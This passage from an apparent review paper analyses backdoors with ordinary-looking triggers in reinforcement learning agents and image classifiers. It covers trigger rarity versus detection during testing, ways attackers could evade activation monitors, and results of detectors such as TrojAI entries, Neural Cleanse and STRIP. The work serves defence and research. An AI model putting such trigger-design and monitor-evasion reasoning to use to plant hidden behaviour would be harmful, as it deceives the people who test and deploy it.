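The grid worlds of Ashcraft and colleagues avoid the problem more simply. The total reward for an episode is at most 1, so the attacker can make lava as rewarding as the goal without leaving the normal range. A check for impossible rewards would miss this, but anyone who looked at which actions earned a reward would see that walking into lava was one of them.

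### How often a trigger appears by accident

An in-distribution trigger can set off the backdoor without the attacker. How likely this is can be calculated for the grid worlds, since they place their lava and colours at random. The full grid in Randomized LavaWorld measures 11 by 11 squares including the outer wall, which leaves 81 squares inside. The 3 by 3 block that holds the cross fits into this area in 49 positions. For each position, the cross uses up five of the ten lava squares, its corners have to be empty, and the other five lava squares can be anywhere among the remaining 72. The share of layouts with a cross is therefore about

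$$\frac{49\binom{72}{5}}{\binom{81}{10}} \approx \frac{1}{2{,}740}$$

This calculation leaves out the start and goal squares. If lava can't cover them, the figure rises to about 1 in 2,400. The next table gives the same calculation for the other triggers, along with the number of episodes a tester needs for a 50% chance of seeing each trigger at least once.

| Trigger | Chance per episode | Episodes for an even chance |
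|---|---|---|
| Arrow of three lava squares, one direction | 1 in 26 | 18 |
| Three wall colours in the starting room | 1 in 216 | 150 |
| Cross of five lava squares | 1 in 2,740 | 1,900 |
| Nine wall colours at the end of the corridor | 1 in 10 million | 7 million |
| Both sets of wall colours | 1 in 2.2 billion | 1.5 billion |

The figure for the arrow assumes that the other six squares of its 3 by 3 block are empty. Arrows in all four directions combined would be about four times as common. For both lava triggers, the backdoor will activate somewhat less often than the table suggests, because the agent sees only part of the grid and may walk past the pattern. But a backdoor that also responds to similar patterns will activate more often.

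Common triggers also disrupt training. If the researchers left accidental arrows in the clean environments, about 13% of the layouts with an arrow in an 8:2 mix would have come from those environments, where the agent earns nothing for entering the lava. For the cross, the share would be only about 0.15%. Some runs in Randomized LavaWorld may therefore have failed because their trigger was too common, rather than because it was in-distribution.

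### Too common to hide, too rare to wait for

A rare trigger is less likely to expose the backdoor during testing, but the attacker also can't count on it to appear unless he causes it. Vyas and colleagues choose rarity by defining in-distribution triggers as conditions that are "exceedingly rare" in the natural environment. The 2021 definition doesn't require this, and the arrow would hardly count as exceedingly rare.

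A simple model shows when an attacker can afford to wait. Let $p$ be the chance that the trigger appears in an episode, $N$ the number of episodes in which the buyer tests the agent, and $M$ the number of episodes in which he then uses it. If a single appearance during testing is enough to expose the backdoor, the attacker succeeds with probability

$$(1-p)^N\left(1-(1-p)^M\right)$$

The first factor is the chance that the trigger does not appear during testing, and the second is the chance that it appears at least once afterwards. With the best choice of $p$, the attacker has a 25% chance of success if the buyer uses the agent for as long as he tests it. That chance rises to about 72% if he uses it ten times as long, and to about 95% if he uses it a hundred times as long. With 100 test episodes and 10,000 episodes of use, the cross comes close to the best choice.

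For an attacker who doesn't care when the backdoor activates, the dilemma is serious only if the buyer tests extensively. The attacker's risk may be even lower than the model predicts, since one bad episode can look like an ordinary failure. One wrong turn would not seem suspicious in a car that already fails in 2% of clean episodes. However, a buyer who suspects a certain kind of trigger can create unusual layouts instead of waiting for them to occur.

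An attacker who can arrange the trigger himself doesn't face this dilemma, and a rare trigger can also help his backdoor survive further training. Wang and colleagues retrained their poisoned agents on 1,000 ordinary matches. The agents' win rate in matches with the trigger rose by 7 to 15 percentage points in three of the four games and fell by 5 in the other. In all four, it remained below their win rate in matches without the trigger. The researchers suspect that the agents kept the losing behavior because ordinary matches seldom contain the trigger.

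### Possible frames, impossible sequences

Rarity makes it hard to call the blocks that follow the car an in-distribution trigger, because they have to stay in position while the car drives. Even if blocks already in position had a 90% chance of staying there at each step, which is generous, they would last 100 steps only about once in 38,000 tries, and an episode can last 1,000 steps.

Ashcraft and colleagues suggest that any sequence with a probability above zero counts as in-distribution. That definition would include sequences so unlikely that nobody would see them in the lifetime of the simulation.

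A monitor that records the whole episode could detect two blocks moving in step with the car, even though the car's policy has no memory and receives only one frame at a time. The trigger is then in-distribution for the agent but effectively out-of-distribution for the monitor. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to show the trigger only briefly, and a car without memory would return to its normal behaviour as soon as the blocks moved away.

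Some triggers spread over time avoid this difficulty. In Colorful Memory, the agent sees coloured squares in the starting room and later at the end of the corridor. The game picks both sets at random, so it can produce the full sequence, even if rarely. Whether the opponent who stands still is an in-distribution trigger depends on what counts as the environment. The rules allow any player to pause for 100 steps, but a player trained to win would have little reason to do so, and a monitor familiar with normal opponents might flag the pause.

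### From hard to detect to easy to activate

Ashcraft and Karra gave different reasons for concern in their two papers on in-distribution triggers. In 2021, they expected their attack to be "more difficult to detect or mitigate, even through human inspection". In 2025, they and their new co-authors said the threat was greater because the triggers are easy to activate, and did not repeat the argument about anomaly detection.

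They also concede that an in-distribution trigger may be less stealthy, because it can turn up in the buyer's tests. Out-of-distribution triggers are "easy to hide and easy for models to learn" but difficult to activate in the real world. On this view, the patch is the better choice for an attacker who mainly wants his model to pass testing.

The two positions are compatible because a patch is harder to discover before deployment than an in-distribution trigger, but a monitor that looks for unusual inputs during deployment is more likely to catch the patch. Neither the 2021 nor the 2025 experiments tested a detector.

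## Tests of detectors on reinforcement learning agents

Other researchers have run detectors on agents whose triggers look like an ordinary part of the environment. Vyas and colleagues tried to remove or detect the trigger while the agent was running. TrojAI, an IARPA program, gave outside teams trained agents and asked them to identify the poisoned ones. If the environment can produce the trigger, removing or detecting it while the agent runs should be harder for a detector that examines observations. It is much less clear that this should affect the task of identifying poisoned agents.

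### A white square and a missing tile

Vyas and colleagues first tested safe-subspace projection, a defence by Bharti and colleagues that removes everything from an observation except the directions in which clean play varies most. They compared two triggers in Breakout. One was the white square in the top left corner that Bharti and colleagues had used, which Vyas and colleagues describe as 3 by 3 pixels. The other was a single missing tile in the wall of bricks. Vyas and colleagues planted the second backdoor with the strong attack from TrojDRL, which Bharti and colleagues had used for the first. The comparison is fairly direct because the game, the defence and the method of attack were the same for both triggers.

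With the white square on the screen, projection restored the agent's score to slightly above its level in the clean game. With the missing tile, the score stayed low no matter how many clean samples the defence used. The researchers then fixed the number of samples at 32,768 and varied how many directions the projection kept. The score improved slightly when it kept more than 25,000, but they did not take this as proof that the defence was starting to work. They stopped at 28,000 directions, and a Breakout observation has only 28,224, so projection at that setting hardly changes the observation. The small improvement probably came from the agent seeing the game more clearly, not from the removal of the trigger.

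The missing tile survives the defence because bricks disappear all the time in Breakout, so the pixels in the wall vary a lot in clean play. The defence has to preserve those pixels so that the agent can tell which bricks are left. The top left corner hardly ever changes, so the defence can discard it without harming the agent's play.

It is doubtful, however, that the missing tile is an in-distribution trigger. Vyas and colleagues write that it could plausibly occur in the game's observation space but that the game's mechanics make it practically impossible. The 2021 definition requires that the environment can produce the observation, so it puts the missing tile in the same category as the white square. Vyas and colleagues use the term more loosely, for triggers that fit the "anticipated distribution" of the environment. They also say that triggers are outliers by definition, because they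 should appear only when the adversary intervenes.

They therefore tested a trigger that looks ordinary but that the game does not produce. An attacker would have to edit the screen to use it, as with a patch. A monitor that knew the rules of Breakout might also catch it, for example by comparing the number of missing bricks with the score. But the result still counts against projection as a defence against in-distribution triggers, because a gap that the game could produce would lie along much the same directions, and the projection would keep it for the same reason.

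The defence also took several days to run, longer than it had taken to train the agent. This is a serious drawback even when the trigger is a patch, because Bharti and colleagues designed the defence for users who lack the resources to train their own agent.

### Looking inside the agent

Vyas and colleagues next looked for the trigger in the agent's activations. They switched from Breakout to Ashcraft and Karra's lava grid world, with a cross of lava as the trigger. They trained one clean agent and one backdoored agent for 60 million frames. Both succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 episodes without the trigger.

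They then recorded the activity of the 256 neurons in the part of the network that chooses actions, over 1,000 episodes in which the agent saw the goal and 1,000 in which it saw the trigger. The goal episodes gave 3,682 observations and the trigger episodes gave 3,219. Some neurons responded quite differently to the goal and the trigger, and these differences were statistically significant under a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another.

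This alone is weak evidence of a backdoor. A green goal square and a cross of lava look different, so a clean agent's neurons would presumably also respond differently to them. Showing the clean agent the same crosses would be the obvious control, but Vyas and colleagues report no such comparison.

Their classifier is a more practical test. It works in three steps:

1. Record 64 neurons during 10,000 episodes without the trigger.
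2. For each neuron, find a low and a high cut-off that enclose nearly all of its values, such as the 2nd and 98th percentiles.
3. While the agent is in use, count the activations that fall outside these limits, and flag the episode if the count exceeds a threshold.

The researchers combined three low cut-offs with three high ones to make nine classifiers, and tested each at thresholds from 1 to 80. The best setting, which used the 2nd and 98th percentiles, caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. The highest AUROC is reported as 0.98 in the paper's results section but 0.96 in its introduction.

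The defender can set the cut-offs without an example of the trigger, but Vyas and colleagues used triggered episodes to find the best setting. This probably made little difference, since most of the nine classifiers had an AUROC above 0.95.

False alarms are a bigger problem. The best classifier has an F1 score of 0.94. This score combines the share of triggers the classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Its detection and false alarm rates give this score if half of all episodes contain a trigger. If only one episode in a thousand does, it raises about 33 false alarms for every correct one. Vyas and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could hand control to a human operator after an alarm. The operator would then have to take over in 3% of episodes without a trigger.

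This method is still anomaly detection, since it learns what is normal from clean episodes and flags departures, but it measures them in the network instead of in the observation. Ashcraft and Karra argued that a pattern the environment produces is not an anomaly. In this experiment, the game can produce the cross, but the agent's response to it is still unusual.

The method depends on the trigger being rare. Vyas and colleagues left episodes with the cross out of the clean data, but a defender who recorded ordinary play would capture some crosses. If the cross appeared in more than about 2% of the recorded observations, a neuron's response to it could raise the 98th percentile enough for the classifier to treat that response as normal.

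### What one agent can show

The experiment shows that an in-distribution trigger can leave a detectable trace in an agent's activations, but not how often this happens, because it tested only one agent. Running more episodes would only make the estimated detection rate more precise for that agent. Another agent with the same backdoor might process the cross with different neurons or respond to it less strongly.

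Vyas and colleagues did not compare kinds of trigger. They planted no patch in the lava world, so their results don't show whether a patch would have been easier to find in the activations than the cross. The activation classifier caught the cross, but they did not run it on the Breakout agent, so we don't know whether it would catch the trigger that projection missed there.

Finally, the attacker in this experiment did not try to evade the classifier. An attacker who controls the training could, for instance, penalise the agent whenever its activations leave their usual range. This might weaken the backdoor, but only an experiment could show by how much.

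Vyas and co-authors reported in 2025 that defences that focus on observations miss backdoors planted after training. Many of the TrojAI detectors examine the agent's weights instead, which does not require observing the trigger.

### LavaWorld and Randomized LavaWorld in the TrojAI competition

In each round of TrojAI, the evaluation team trained clean and poisoned models, released some with labels, and kept the others on a closed server at NIST. Competing teams submitted programs that estimated the probability that each hidden model was poisoned. The reinforcement learning rounds used the four environments of Ashcraft and colleagues, of which only LavaWorld has an out-of-distribution trigger.

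The program's final report, published in 2026, gives scores for the same types of detector on LavaWorld and Randomized LavaWorld. One detector computes summary statistics for each layer of an agent's network, such as the mean, spread and largest values of the weights, and passes them to a standard classifier that has learned from the labelled agents how these statistics tend to differ in poisoned networks. The other, simpler detector treats the weights as a list of numbers and looks for a weighted sum that separates poisoned agents from clean ones. Its designers tested seven versions, which differ in how they select, rescale and sort the weights.

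| Detector | AUROC on LavaWorld | AUROC on Randomized LavaWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using statistics of the weights | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Weighted sum of the weights, seven versions | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.81 to 0.89 |
| Best other detector | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both weight-based detectors did worse on the in-distribution trigger. For the weighted sum, AUROC understates the difference. TrojAI also scored detectors by cross-entropy, which measures how far their probabilities are from the truth and penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Lower is better, and a detector that always answered 50% would score 0.69. The seven versions scored between 0.05 and 0.10 on LavaWorld but between 0.65 and 0.79 on Randomized LavaWorld. They still ranked most poisoned agents above clean ones, but their probabilities were about as accurate as answering 50% every time.

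However, the best other detector separated the agents almost perfectly in both rounds, so whatever made Randomized LavaWorld harder did not hide the backdoors from every method. Vyas and colleagues mention another detector that succeeded in both rounds, by Acharya and co-authors. It measures how strongly each number in the observation affects the agent's estimate of how much better one action is than the alternatives.

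The scores also leave out the clearest difference between the two triggers, which appears only when a trigger is used. According to the final report, ordinary LavaWorld observations consist of whole numbers from 0 to 10. Ashcraft and colleagues added between 20 and 200 to each number or multiplied it by 10 to 24. A monitor that raised an alarm at any number above 10 would catch every additive trigger at the first step and nearly every multiplicative one soon after, with no false alarms. It would miss the cross, because lava has the same code whether or not it is part of a trigger. A detector that examines only the weights can't use this difference, so its scores can't confirm or refute the claim that in-distribution triggers are harder to spot in the input.

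### Why the two rounds are not like for like

LavaWorld and Randomized LavaWorld differ in many ways besides the trigger. Ashcraft and colleagues used different software libraries and network layer sizes to train agents for the two environments. A detector that reads weights could be sensitive to either difference.

Training length could matter even within one environment. In LavaWorld, the researchers stopped training a clean agent once it succeeded in 98% of episodes. A poisoned agent had to reach that level and also succeed in more than 95% of triggered episodes, which probably took longer. If TrojAI's agents came from the same procedure, a detector could have scored well by detecting longer training, even if it detected nothing about backdoors. Backdoors in LavaWorld would then seem easier to detect than they are.

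The agents' training data poses a similar problem, because poisoned agents in Randomized LavaWorld met crosses far more often than they would have in ordinary play. To find out whether a detector responds to the backdoor or to the frequent crosses, one could train agents on the same layouts with normal rewards. If the detector flagged these agents too, it would be detecting the training data rather than the misbehaviour.

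The information available to competing teams also differed between rounds. In *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard*, Majurski (2023) told participants they would receive a single example agent at first. The organisers planned to release more once scores stopped improving, and added a leaderboard column showing which release was available when a team submitted its detector. A score from early in the round therefore reflects a harder task than a later one. The two weight-based detectors in the table needed many labelled agents. For one of them, the final report lists 238 agents for LavaWorld and 222 for Randomized LavaWorld.

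NIST's *Results*, a page of the competition's documentation, warns that the leaderboard's cross-entropy scores apply only to the dataset on which a detector was evaluated and don't indicate its general quality. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, and the results table shows only each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy, so part of a good score may come from repeated attempts on the same hidden agents. The organisers kept a separate set of agents to check for this.

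For someone who downloads a single agent, the need for labelled examples is a bigger obstacle than any of these. Vyas and colleagues object that few users have the resources to train hundreds of agents to check one. A user could use someone else's detector, but it would have been trained on other agents, probably with a different task and different triggers.

### Detectors on the three in-distribution rounds

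The final report analyses the other reinforcement learning rounds in more detail, but only for detectors that met a minimum standard, so the averages below exclude detectors that failed. This part of the report omits LavaWorld, so these averages can't be compared with results from an out-of-distribution round.

| Environment | Date | Agents | Detectors | Average AUROC | Range of team averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
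| Randomized LavaWorld | August 2023 | 296 | 19 | 0.989 | 0.961 to 0.999 |
| Colorful Memory | September 2024 | 48 | 17 | 0.947 | 0.923 to 0.981 |
| Safety Gymnasium | October 2024 | 80 | 8 | 0.950 | 0.932 to 0.999 |

Several teams came close to a perfect ranking in all three environments. These numbers would be close to 0.5 if in-distribution triggers made a backdoor undetectable by any means. Colorful Memory is a particularly good test because no score based on the probability of the input could identify its colour patterns, yet the detectors still found most of the poisoned agents.

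The ranking of the three rounds means little. TrojAI released fewer labelled models over the years, sometimes only one clean and one poisoned example, to encourage methods that need less data. This could explain the lower scores in 2024. The agents in Colorful Memory also have a memory, which may change what a backdoor looks like in the weights.

AUROC doesn't show how many clean agents a detector would reject, but the final report gives enough detail to work this out. For Colorful Memory, it separates agents with a 100% attack success rate from the rest, and finds that the detectors correctly classified 84.6% of the first group and 89.5% of the second. It concludes that a higher attack success rate makes a backdoor harder to detect. But the two groups are equal in size and match the 24 poisoned and 24 clean agents that Ashcraft and colleagues selected, where every poisoned agent had a 100%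 success rate. The comparison is therefore almost certainly between poisoned and clean agents. If so, the detectors missed about 15% of the poisoned agents and wrongly flagged about 11% of the clean ones.

The same applies to Safety Gymnasium, where the dividing line is a success rate of 88% on the triggered task. Clean cars almost never drive to the red circle and poisoned ones nearly always do when they see the trigger, so this line also separates clean from poisoned. The detectors correctly classified 92% of the clean cars and 87% of the poisoned ones.

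### A few agents cause many of the errors

Each of the 17 detectors judged 48 Colorful Memory agents, giving 816 verdicts. The published percentages work out to 106 wrong verdicts, which were unevenly distributed.

A third of the agents had no trigger at the end of the corridor. In Ashcraft and colleagues' design, these would be the agents with only the three-square trigger in the starting room, along with their clean counterparts. The detectors were right about them 77% of the time, compared with 92% for the others. The three-square trigger is by far the most common of the three in ordinary play, so the lower accuracy could mean that common triggers are harder to detect. But it is also the smallest trigger, and the agent sees it at the start and has to remember it all the way down the corridor. The group has only 16 agents, which is too few to tell which of these matters, if any.

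Among the other 32 agents, four account for 34 of the 44 errors. Twelve of the 17 detectors misclassified one of those four. For the remaining 28 agents, only about 2% of the verdicts were wrong. All the triggers were equally likely colourings of the same nine squares, so rarity can't explain why the four agents were so much harder to judge. Some other difference between the agents must have mattered more, perhaps chance differences in training. This is a good reason to be cautious about results from the single backdoored agent that Vyas and colleagues tested.

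It also casts doubt on some of the patterns in the scores described in the final report. In Safety Gymnasium, the detectors were right 95% of the time when the second of the two trigger blocks was less than about 201 degrees around from the first, and 82% of the time when it was further. The trigger itself is unlikely to be the cause of this difference. The car's sensor does not distinguish the two blocks, so a second block 240 degrees around from the first gives the same reading as one 120 degrees around, with the blocks swapped. Since the direction of the first block was random, both groups contain the same kinds of arrangement.

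More likely, a few difficult agents happened to fall into one of the groups. The published margins of error, about 2 and 5 percentage points, make the difference look more certain than it is because they were calculated as if the eight detectors' verdicts on one agent were independent results.

Network size had no consistent effect either. The final report argues that backdoors are easier to hide in larger models from detectors that examine weights. In Safety Gymnasium, deeper networks were harder to judge than shallow ones, but narrow networks were harder than wide ones. In Colorful Memory, 82% of verdicts were correct for the smaller networks, compared with 92% for the larger ones. All of these networks are tiny by current standards, so the results are a poor guide to large ones.

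### Searching for a trigger by playing

A defender can also look for a backdoor in the agent's behaviour, as *BehaviorGuard* and *Plan2Cleanse* do. The behaviour changes in the same way whether the trigger is a patch or an ordinary part of the scene, so the defender doesn't have to recognise the trigger, but must still make it appear or wait until it does.

Detection methods developed for images do not carry over easily to reinforcement learning agents. Ashcraft and colleagues note that TrojDRL's designers ran Neural Cleanse on their own poisoned Atari agents and it failed, even though the trigger was a small square in a corner, the type Neural Cleanse was meant to find. A detector can therefore fail on a reinforcement learning agent even when the trigger is out-of-distribution.

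PolicyCleanse, a defence that Guo and co-authors published in 2023, searches for triggers in moves instead of pixels. It is for competitive games, in which an opponent can set off the backdoor by acting in a certain way. As Vyas and colleagues describe it, the method trains a second policy to imitate possible triggers, with the reward reversed so that this policy learns to make the agent under test perform badly. If the agent's accumulated reward collapses after a certain sequence of moves, that sequence probably works as a trigger. The defender then repairs the agent by training it further on a mixture of ordinary episodes and episodes with the suspected trigger.

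PolicyCleanse was designed for triggers that consist of an opponent's moves, such as the pause in BACKDOORL. These triggers are in-distribution in the sense that the rules of the game allow them. This reverses the usual argument that in-distribution triggers are harder to detect than patches, because a defender can find them by searching through legal moves. The same search would miss a backdoor that responds only to a patch, such as a grey square in the corner of the screen, because no sequence of moves would draw one.

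Vyas and colleagues point out that the search takes a lot of computing power and applies only to competitive games. It may also flag clean agents as backdoored. Ashcraft and colleagues cite work by Gleave and co-authors in which one agent learned moves that made another play badly, even though the victims had no planted backdoor. A sharp fall in reward therefore shows that an opponent can exploit the agent, but not that someone planted a backdoor.

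TrojAI has no results that establish how well such searches work. The evaluation team only briefly explored backdoors in games with several agents, and none of its reinforcement learning rounds used an opponent as the trigger. The closest case is Safety Gymnasium. The final report compares the two blocks in that environment to malicious bystanders who wait for the right moment to surround a robot.

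Whether brute force could find this trigger depends on how precisely the blocks' positions have to match it. Ashcraft and colleagues considered it unlikely, because the blocks can be in practically infinitely many positions. But suppose that the backdoor activates whenever both blocks are within 5 degrees of the right angles, and that the defender knows the number of blocks and their required distance. The blocks in these experiments were always at least 30 degrees apart, so 558 arrangements would cover all the possibilities. Trying ten distances as well would raise that to 5,580. A simulator can run that many episodes without much trouble, and the defender would only have to notice that the car now drives to the red circle.

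The same approach would fail against the nine wall colours if the agent responded only to the exact pattern. It would be more likely to work against an agent trained without close-to-trigger environments, because that agent may also misbehave in similar rooms. The defender's chances therefore depend on how much effort the attacker has put into making the backdoor precise.

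## Experiments with everyday objects as triggers in images

Triggers are easier to compare fairly in image classifiers, because researchers can plant a patch and an everyday object in the same dataset and run the same detectors on both. But the best-known study of everyday objects did not include a patch, and most of the objects researchers have tried differ from a patch in size and position as well as in being ordinary.

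### Green cars and rare aircraft

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues planted backdoors that respond to features a photograph already contains. In federated learning, many participants each train a copy of a shared model on their private data, and a server averages the results. The researchers divided CIFAR-10 among 100 simulated participants and picked three kinds of car picture: green cars (30 images), cars with a racing stripe (21), and cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes (12). The attacker labelled cars with the chosen feature as "bird", without having to edit any of the pictures.

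Besides poisoning data, the attacker scaled up his changes to the model so that they would survive the averaging. After one round, the shared model labelled almost all of the test images that had the feature as "bird", while poisoned data alone had no such effect. The test images were 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photographs, so this is weak evidence about green cars in general.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave every picture with the chosen feature to the attacker, so no honest participant had a correctly labelled picture of, for example, a green car. The backdoor still faded as honest participants continued to train the model, and faded faster for green cars than for striped walls. The researchers suspect that green cars look more like the honest participants' pictures, so those participants' updates overwrite the backdoor. A pixel pattern gave similar results to the green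 cars, although the attacker needed 20,000 clean images to keep the model from labelling most pictures "bird".

The advantage of a semantic trigger is clearest at deployment. In one example, an attacker wants cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. A backdoor lets him use every copy of the advertisement as it is, whereas without one he would have to alter hundreds of billboards.

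In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) studied "edge-case" examples, which are genuine but rare. Each must have a probability of at most $p$ under the data distribution, where $p$ is small but above zero. They exclude $p = 0$ because such out-of-distribution inputs are "relatively easier" to detect. This claim is close to what Ashcraft and Karra proposed a year later, but it rests on earlier work on out-of-distribution images, not on an experiment with backdoors. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) treats edge-case and semantic backdoors as the same thing and says they are probably the stealthiest type, since developers don't even consider such inputs.

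The attackers in *Attack of the Tails* labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes "truck", sevens from old Swedish church records "1", and people in traditional Cretan dress as something unrelated. All of these occur in the world, but none were in the honest participants' datasets. To check that the Swedish digits were rare, the researchers estimated the probability of each image from the activations of a trained digit classifier. The Swedish digits scored far lower than ordinary ones, and a defender could use the same gap to flag them.

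Hongyi Wang and colleagues also tested the attack when honest participants had some of the rare images with correct labels. In all five tasks, the attack weakened as the honest share grew, though it was still fairly strong when honest participants held half of these images. A trigger that is common in clean data is harder to plant, as the theory predicts.

The results with a defence called Krum are better evidence that genuine inputs make detection harder. Krum accepts only the update that is closest to the others. It kept out attackers who only poisoned data, but it also rejected every update from ten honest participants who had correctly labelled Southwest planes. In another test, it excluded an honest participant with 588 photographs of WOW Airlines planes, and the shared model then did badly on those planes. A defence that rejects unusual data can stop a corner patch without excluding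 honest participants, because they don't have pictures with the patch. Attackers who limited how far their updates differed from the shared model got past Krum, which sometimes strengthened the attack by discarding honest updates.

### Sunglasses, tape and earrings

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) used wearable objects as triggers for face recognition. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors. Of these, 535 show no trigger and 2,670 show one of seven objects. For each object, they labeled photographs of people wearing it as one target person and mixed them with clean photographs, so that a quarter of the training data was poisoned. They then retrained the last layers of three existing face-recognition networks, and repeated the process with each volunteer as the target.

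The table gives the range of attack success rates across the three networks, where chance is 10%. The other columns show how often each of four detectors caught the attack. For Neural Cleanse, that means the share of backdoored models it flagged, and for the other three, the share of poisoned photographs they identified.

| Object | Attack success | Neural Cleanse | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | STRIP |
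|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 96 to 100% | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 94 to 100% | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 95 to 99% | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 95 to 99% | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 81 to 98% | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 98 to 99% | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |
| Clip-on earrings | 58 to 85% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

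Some of the successful triggers reduced accuracy on clean photographs. For one network, ResNet50, accuracy on clean faces fell from 99% without a backdoor to 90% with dots or tattoos as the trigger, which an owner might notice.

Earrings failed because of where people wear them. Their size is probably not the reason, since the tattoos are about as small and worked well. On the VGG16 network, earrings succeeded 69% of the time at the ears, but 99% of the time when the researchers digitally moved them to the middle of the face. Moving the other objects down to the neck reduced their success, from 99% to 81% for sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for the bandana. Wenger and colleagues conclude that triggers fail away from the face because the networks make little use of the edges of the picture.

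The results for a third network, DenseNet, don't quite fit this pattern. Sunglasses at the neck still succeeded 100% of the time and bandanas 95%, but accuracy on clean faces fell to 82% and 64%, respectively. The researchers think that the networks had learned to associate some facial features in the poisoned photographs with the target person, and then detected these features in clean photographs too.

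To test an attacker who controls only part of the data, the researchers added photographs of 65 public figures that the attacker couldn't alter. Attacks using sunglasses, bandanas or either tattoo still succeeded at least 97% of the time, but the success rate dropped to 85% for dots and 68% for tape.

Objects that resemble an everyday trigger can also activate the backdoor. More than half of 26 other accessories, especially hats and headbands, activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. Only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated the sunglasses backdoor, because three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean photographs. When the researchers trained new models without these three people, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. The clean photographs of similar objects had trained the network to distinguish them from the trigger, much like the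 "close-to-trigger" environments in the reinforcement learning experiments. An attacker can add such examples on purpose, and adding correctly labelled photographs of other bandanas greatly reduced the false activations.

### Which assumptions the worn objects broke

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, which may explain why it flagged only one of the twenty models backdoored with sunglasses or bandanas, the largest objects in the study. Size can't explain why it flagged none of the tattoo models but six of the ten dot-sticker models. Position doesn't explain that difference either, because the method looks for a pattern in a fixed place, and both the cheek tattoos and the dots move around the frame from one photograph to the next. The cause is hard to determine with ten models per object and no published measurements of how many pixels each object covered.

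STRIP relies on the trigger still working after the image is blended with another. In tests by Wenger and colleagues, it caught only 41% of the photographs with sunglasses at a setting meant to reject 5% of clean ones. The researchers explain that worn objects become less visible when blended, so the predictions vary as they would for a clean face. STRIP did about as well on tape as on bandanas, so the trigger's size hardly mattered.

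Activation clustering and spectral signatures rely on poisoned and clean examples producing different activations. Wenger and colleagues argue that this doesn't hold for everyday objects, because real objects may already be among the features that the network uses for clean pictures. As evidence, they report correlations of 0.33 to 0.86 between the activations for clean faces and for faces with triggers. But they give no such figure for a digital patch, so the correlations don't show that objects differ from patches.

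Another, simpler explanation, unrelated to everyday objects, is that both detectors look for a minority within a class, while most of the photographs in the target's class were poisoned. The training set contained about 428 clean photographs, or 43 per person. For poison to make up a quarter of the data, the attacker needed about 143 poisoned photographs, all labelled with the target's name, so roughly 77% of the photographs under that name were poisoned.

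In its simplest test, activation clustering treats the smaller cluster as the poison, so it would flag the clean photographs. For spectral signatures, suppose the two groups form tight clusters a distance $D$ apart. The class average then lies $0.23D$ from the poisoned photographs and $0.77D$ from the clean ones. The score is the square of this distance, so the clean photographs score about 11 times higher and the defender would remove them first. A corner patch at the same poisoning rate would cause the same problem.

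This could explain why activation clustering had a false positive rate of 58 to 74% and missed 35 to 76% of the poison. The published detector results come only from the models with ten people. A test with the 65 public figures in the training data would have been more informative if the target had been one of them and had more clean photographs than poisoned ones.

### Smiles and flowers from image generators

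Taking thousands of photographs is slow, and some later studies used image generators instead. In *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked classifiers that distinguish photographs of real people from computer-generated faces. They generated faces with a broad smile, with a broad smile and a younger look, or with rough skin, and labelled them "real". Poisoning under 3% of the training data made the classifier classify 97 to 99% of generated faces with the trigger as real, and reduced its accuracy on other images by at most 0.15 percentage points.

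The smile had to be unusually broad. Most faces in the training data showed little or no open mouth, and Han and colleagues chose a trigger that was rare among them. A milder smile succeeded only 86.3% of the time, which they attribute to its similarity to ordinary generated smiles. Making the faces younger as well raised success to 95.1%, because the combination was rarer. The attacker therefore had to use a less ordinary trigger to get a reliable backdoor.

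*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) automated the choice of object. A language model suggests objects that suit the pictures, an image editor adds one of them, and a third model checks that the result looks right. The object looks different in each picture because it is fitted to the scene. For photographs of 15 dog breeds, the triggers were a red flower and a harness. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack on a ResNet-18 network succeeded 95.7% of the time with the flower and 89.7% with the harness, compared with 99.6% for a patch.

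The patch lost this lead when the researchers printed the dog pictures and photographed the prints. The flower still worked 97.6% of the time, while the patch never did. The percentages suggest a test of only 42 pictures, but the gap is too wide to be chance. Real flowers in front of the camera worked in only 65 of 100 photographs, so generated flowers are an imperfect substitute for real ones in training. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) applies the same idea to federated learning, using an image editor to put black sunglasses on people.

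Ruotong Wang and colleagues also attacked object detectors, which find and label every object in a picture and are closer to what a car or robot needs than a classifier is. They trained a widely used detector, YOLOv4, to miss every object in a scene that contained a lemon or a beach ball. With a tenth of the training data poisoned, a real lemon made about 98% of the objects disappear from the output, and a real beach ball about 99%. Training the detector to label everything "aeroplane" instead worked for 70 to 74% of objects. The tests used still photographs, so they don't show whether the backdoor would keep working from frame to frame as a vehicle approached.

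Both teams asked people to find the poisoned images. Han and colleagues showed images to 22 participants, who picked out 61% of those with a white square in the corner but only 9 to 14% of those with a smile or rough skin. The participants picked out even fewer, 7%, of those altered by WaNet, an artificial trigger that slightly warps the whole image. In the study by Ruotong Wang and colleagues, 40 people tried to tell generated harnesses from real ones and were wrong 51% of the time, no better than guessing. People who check training images would therefore have trouble spotting these triggers, but they would have as much trouble with some artificial ones.

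### Separating size from naturalness

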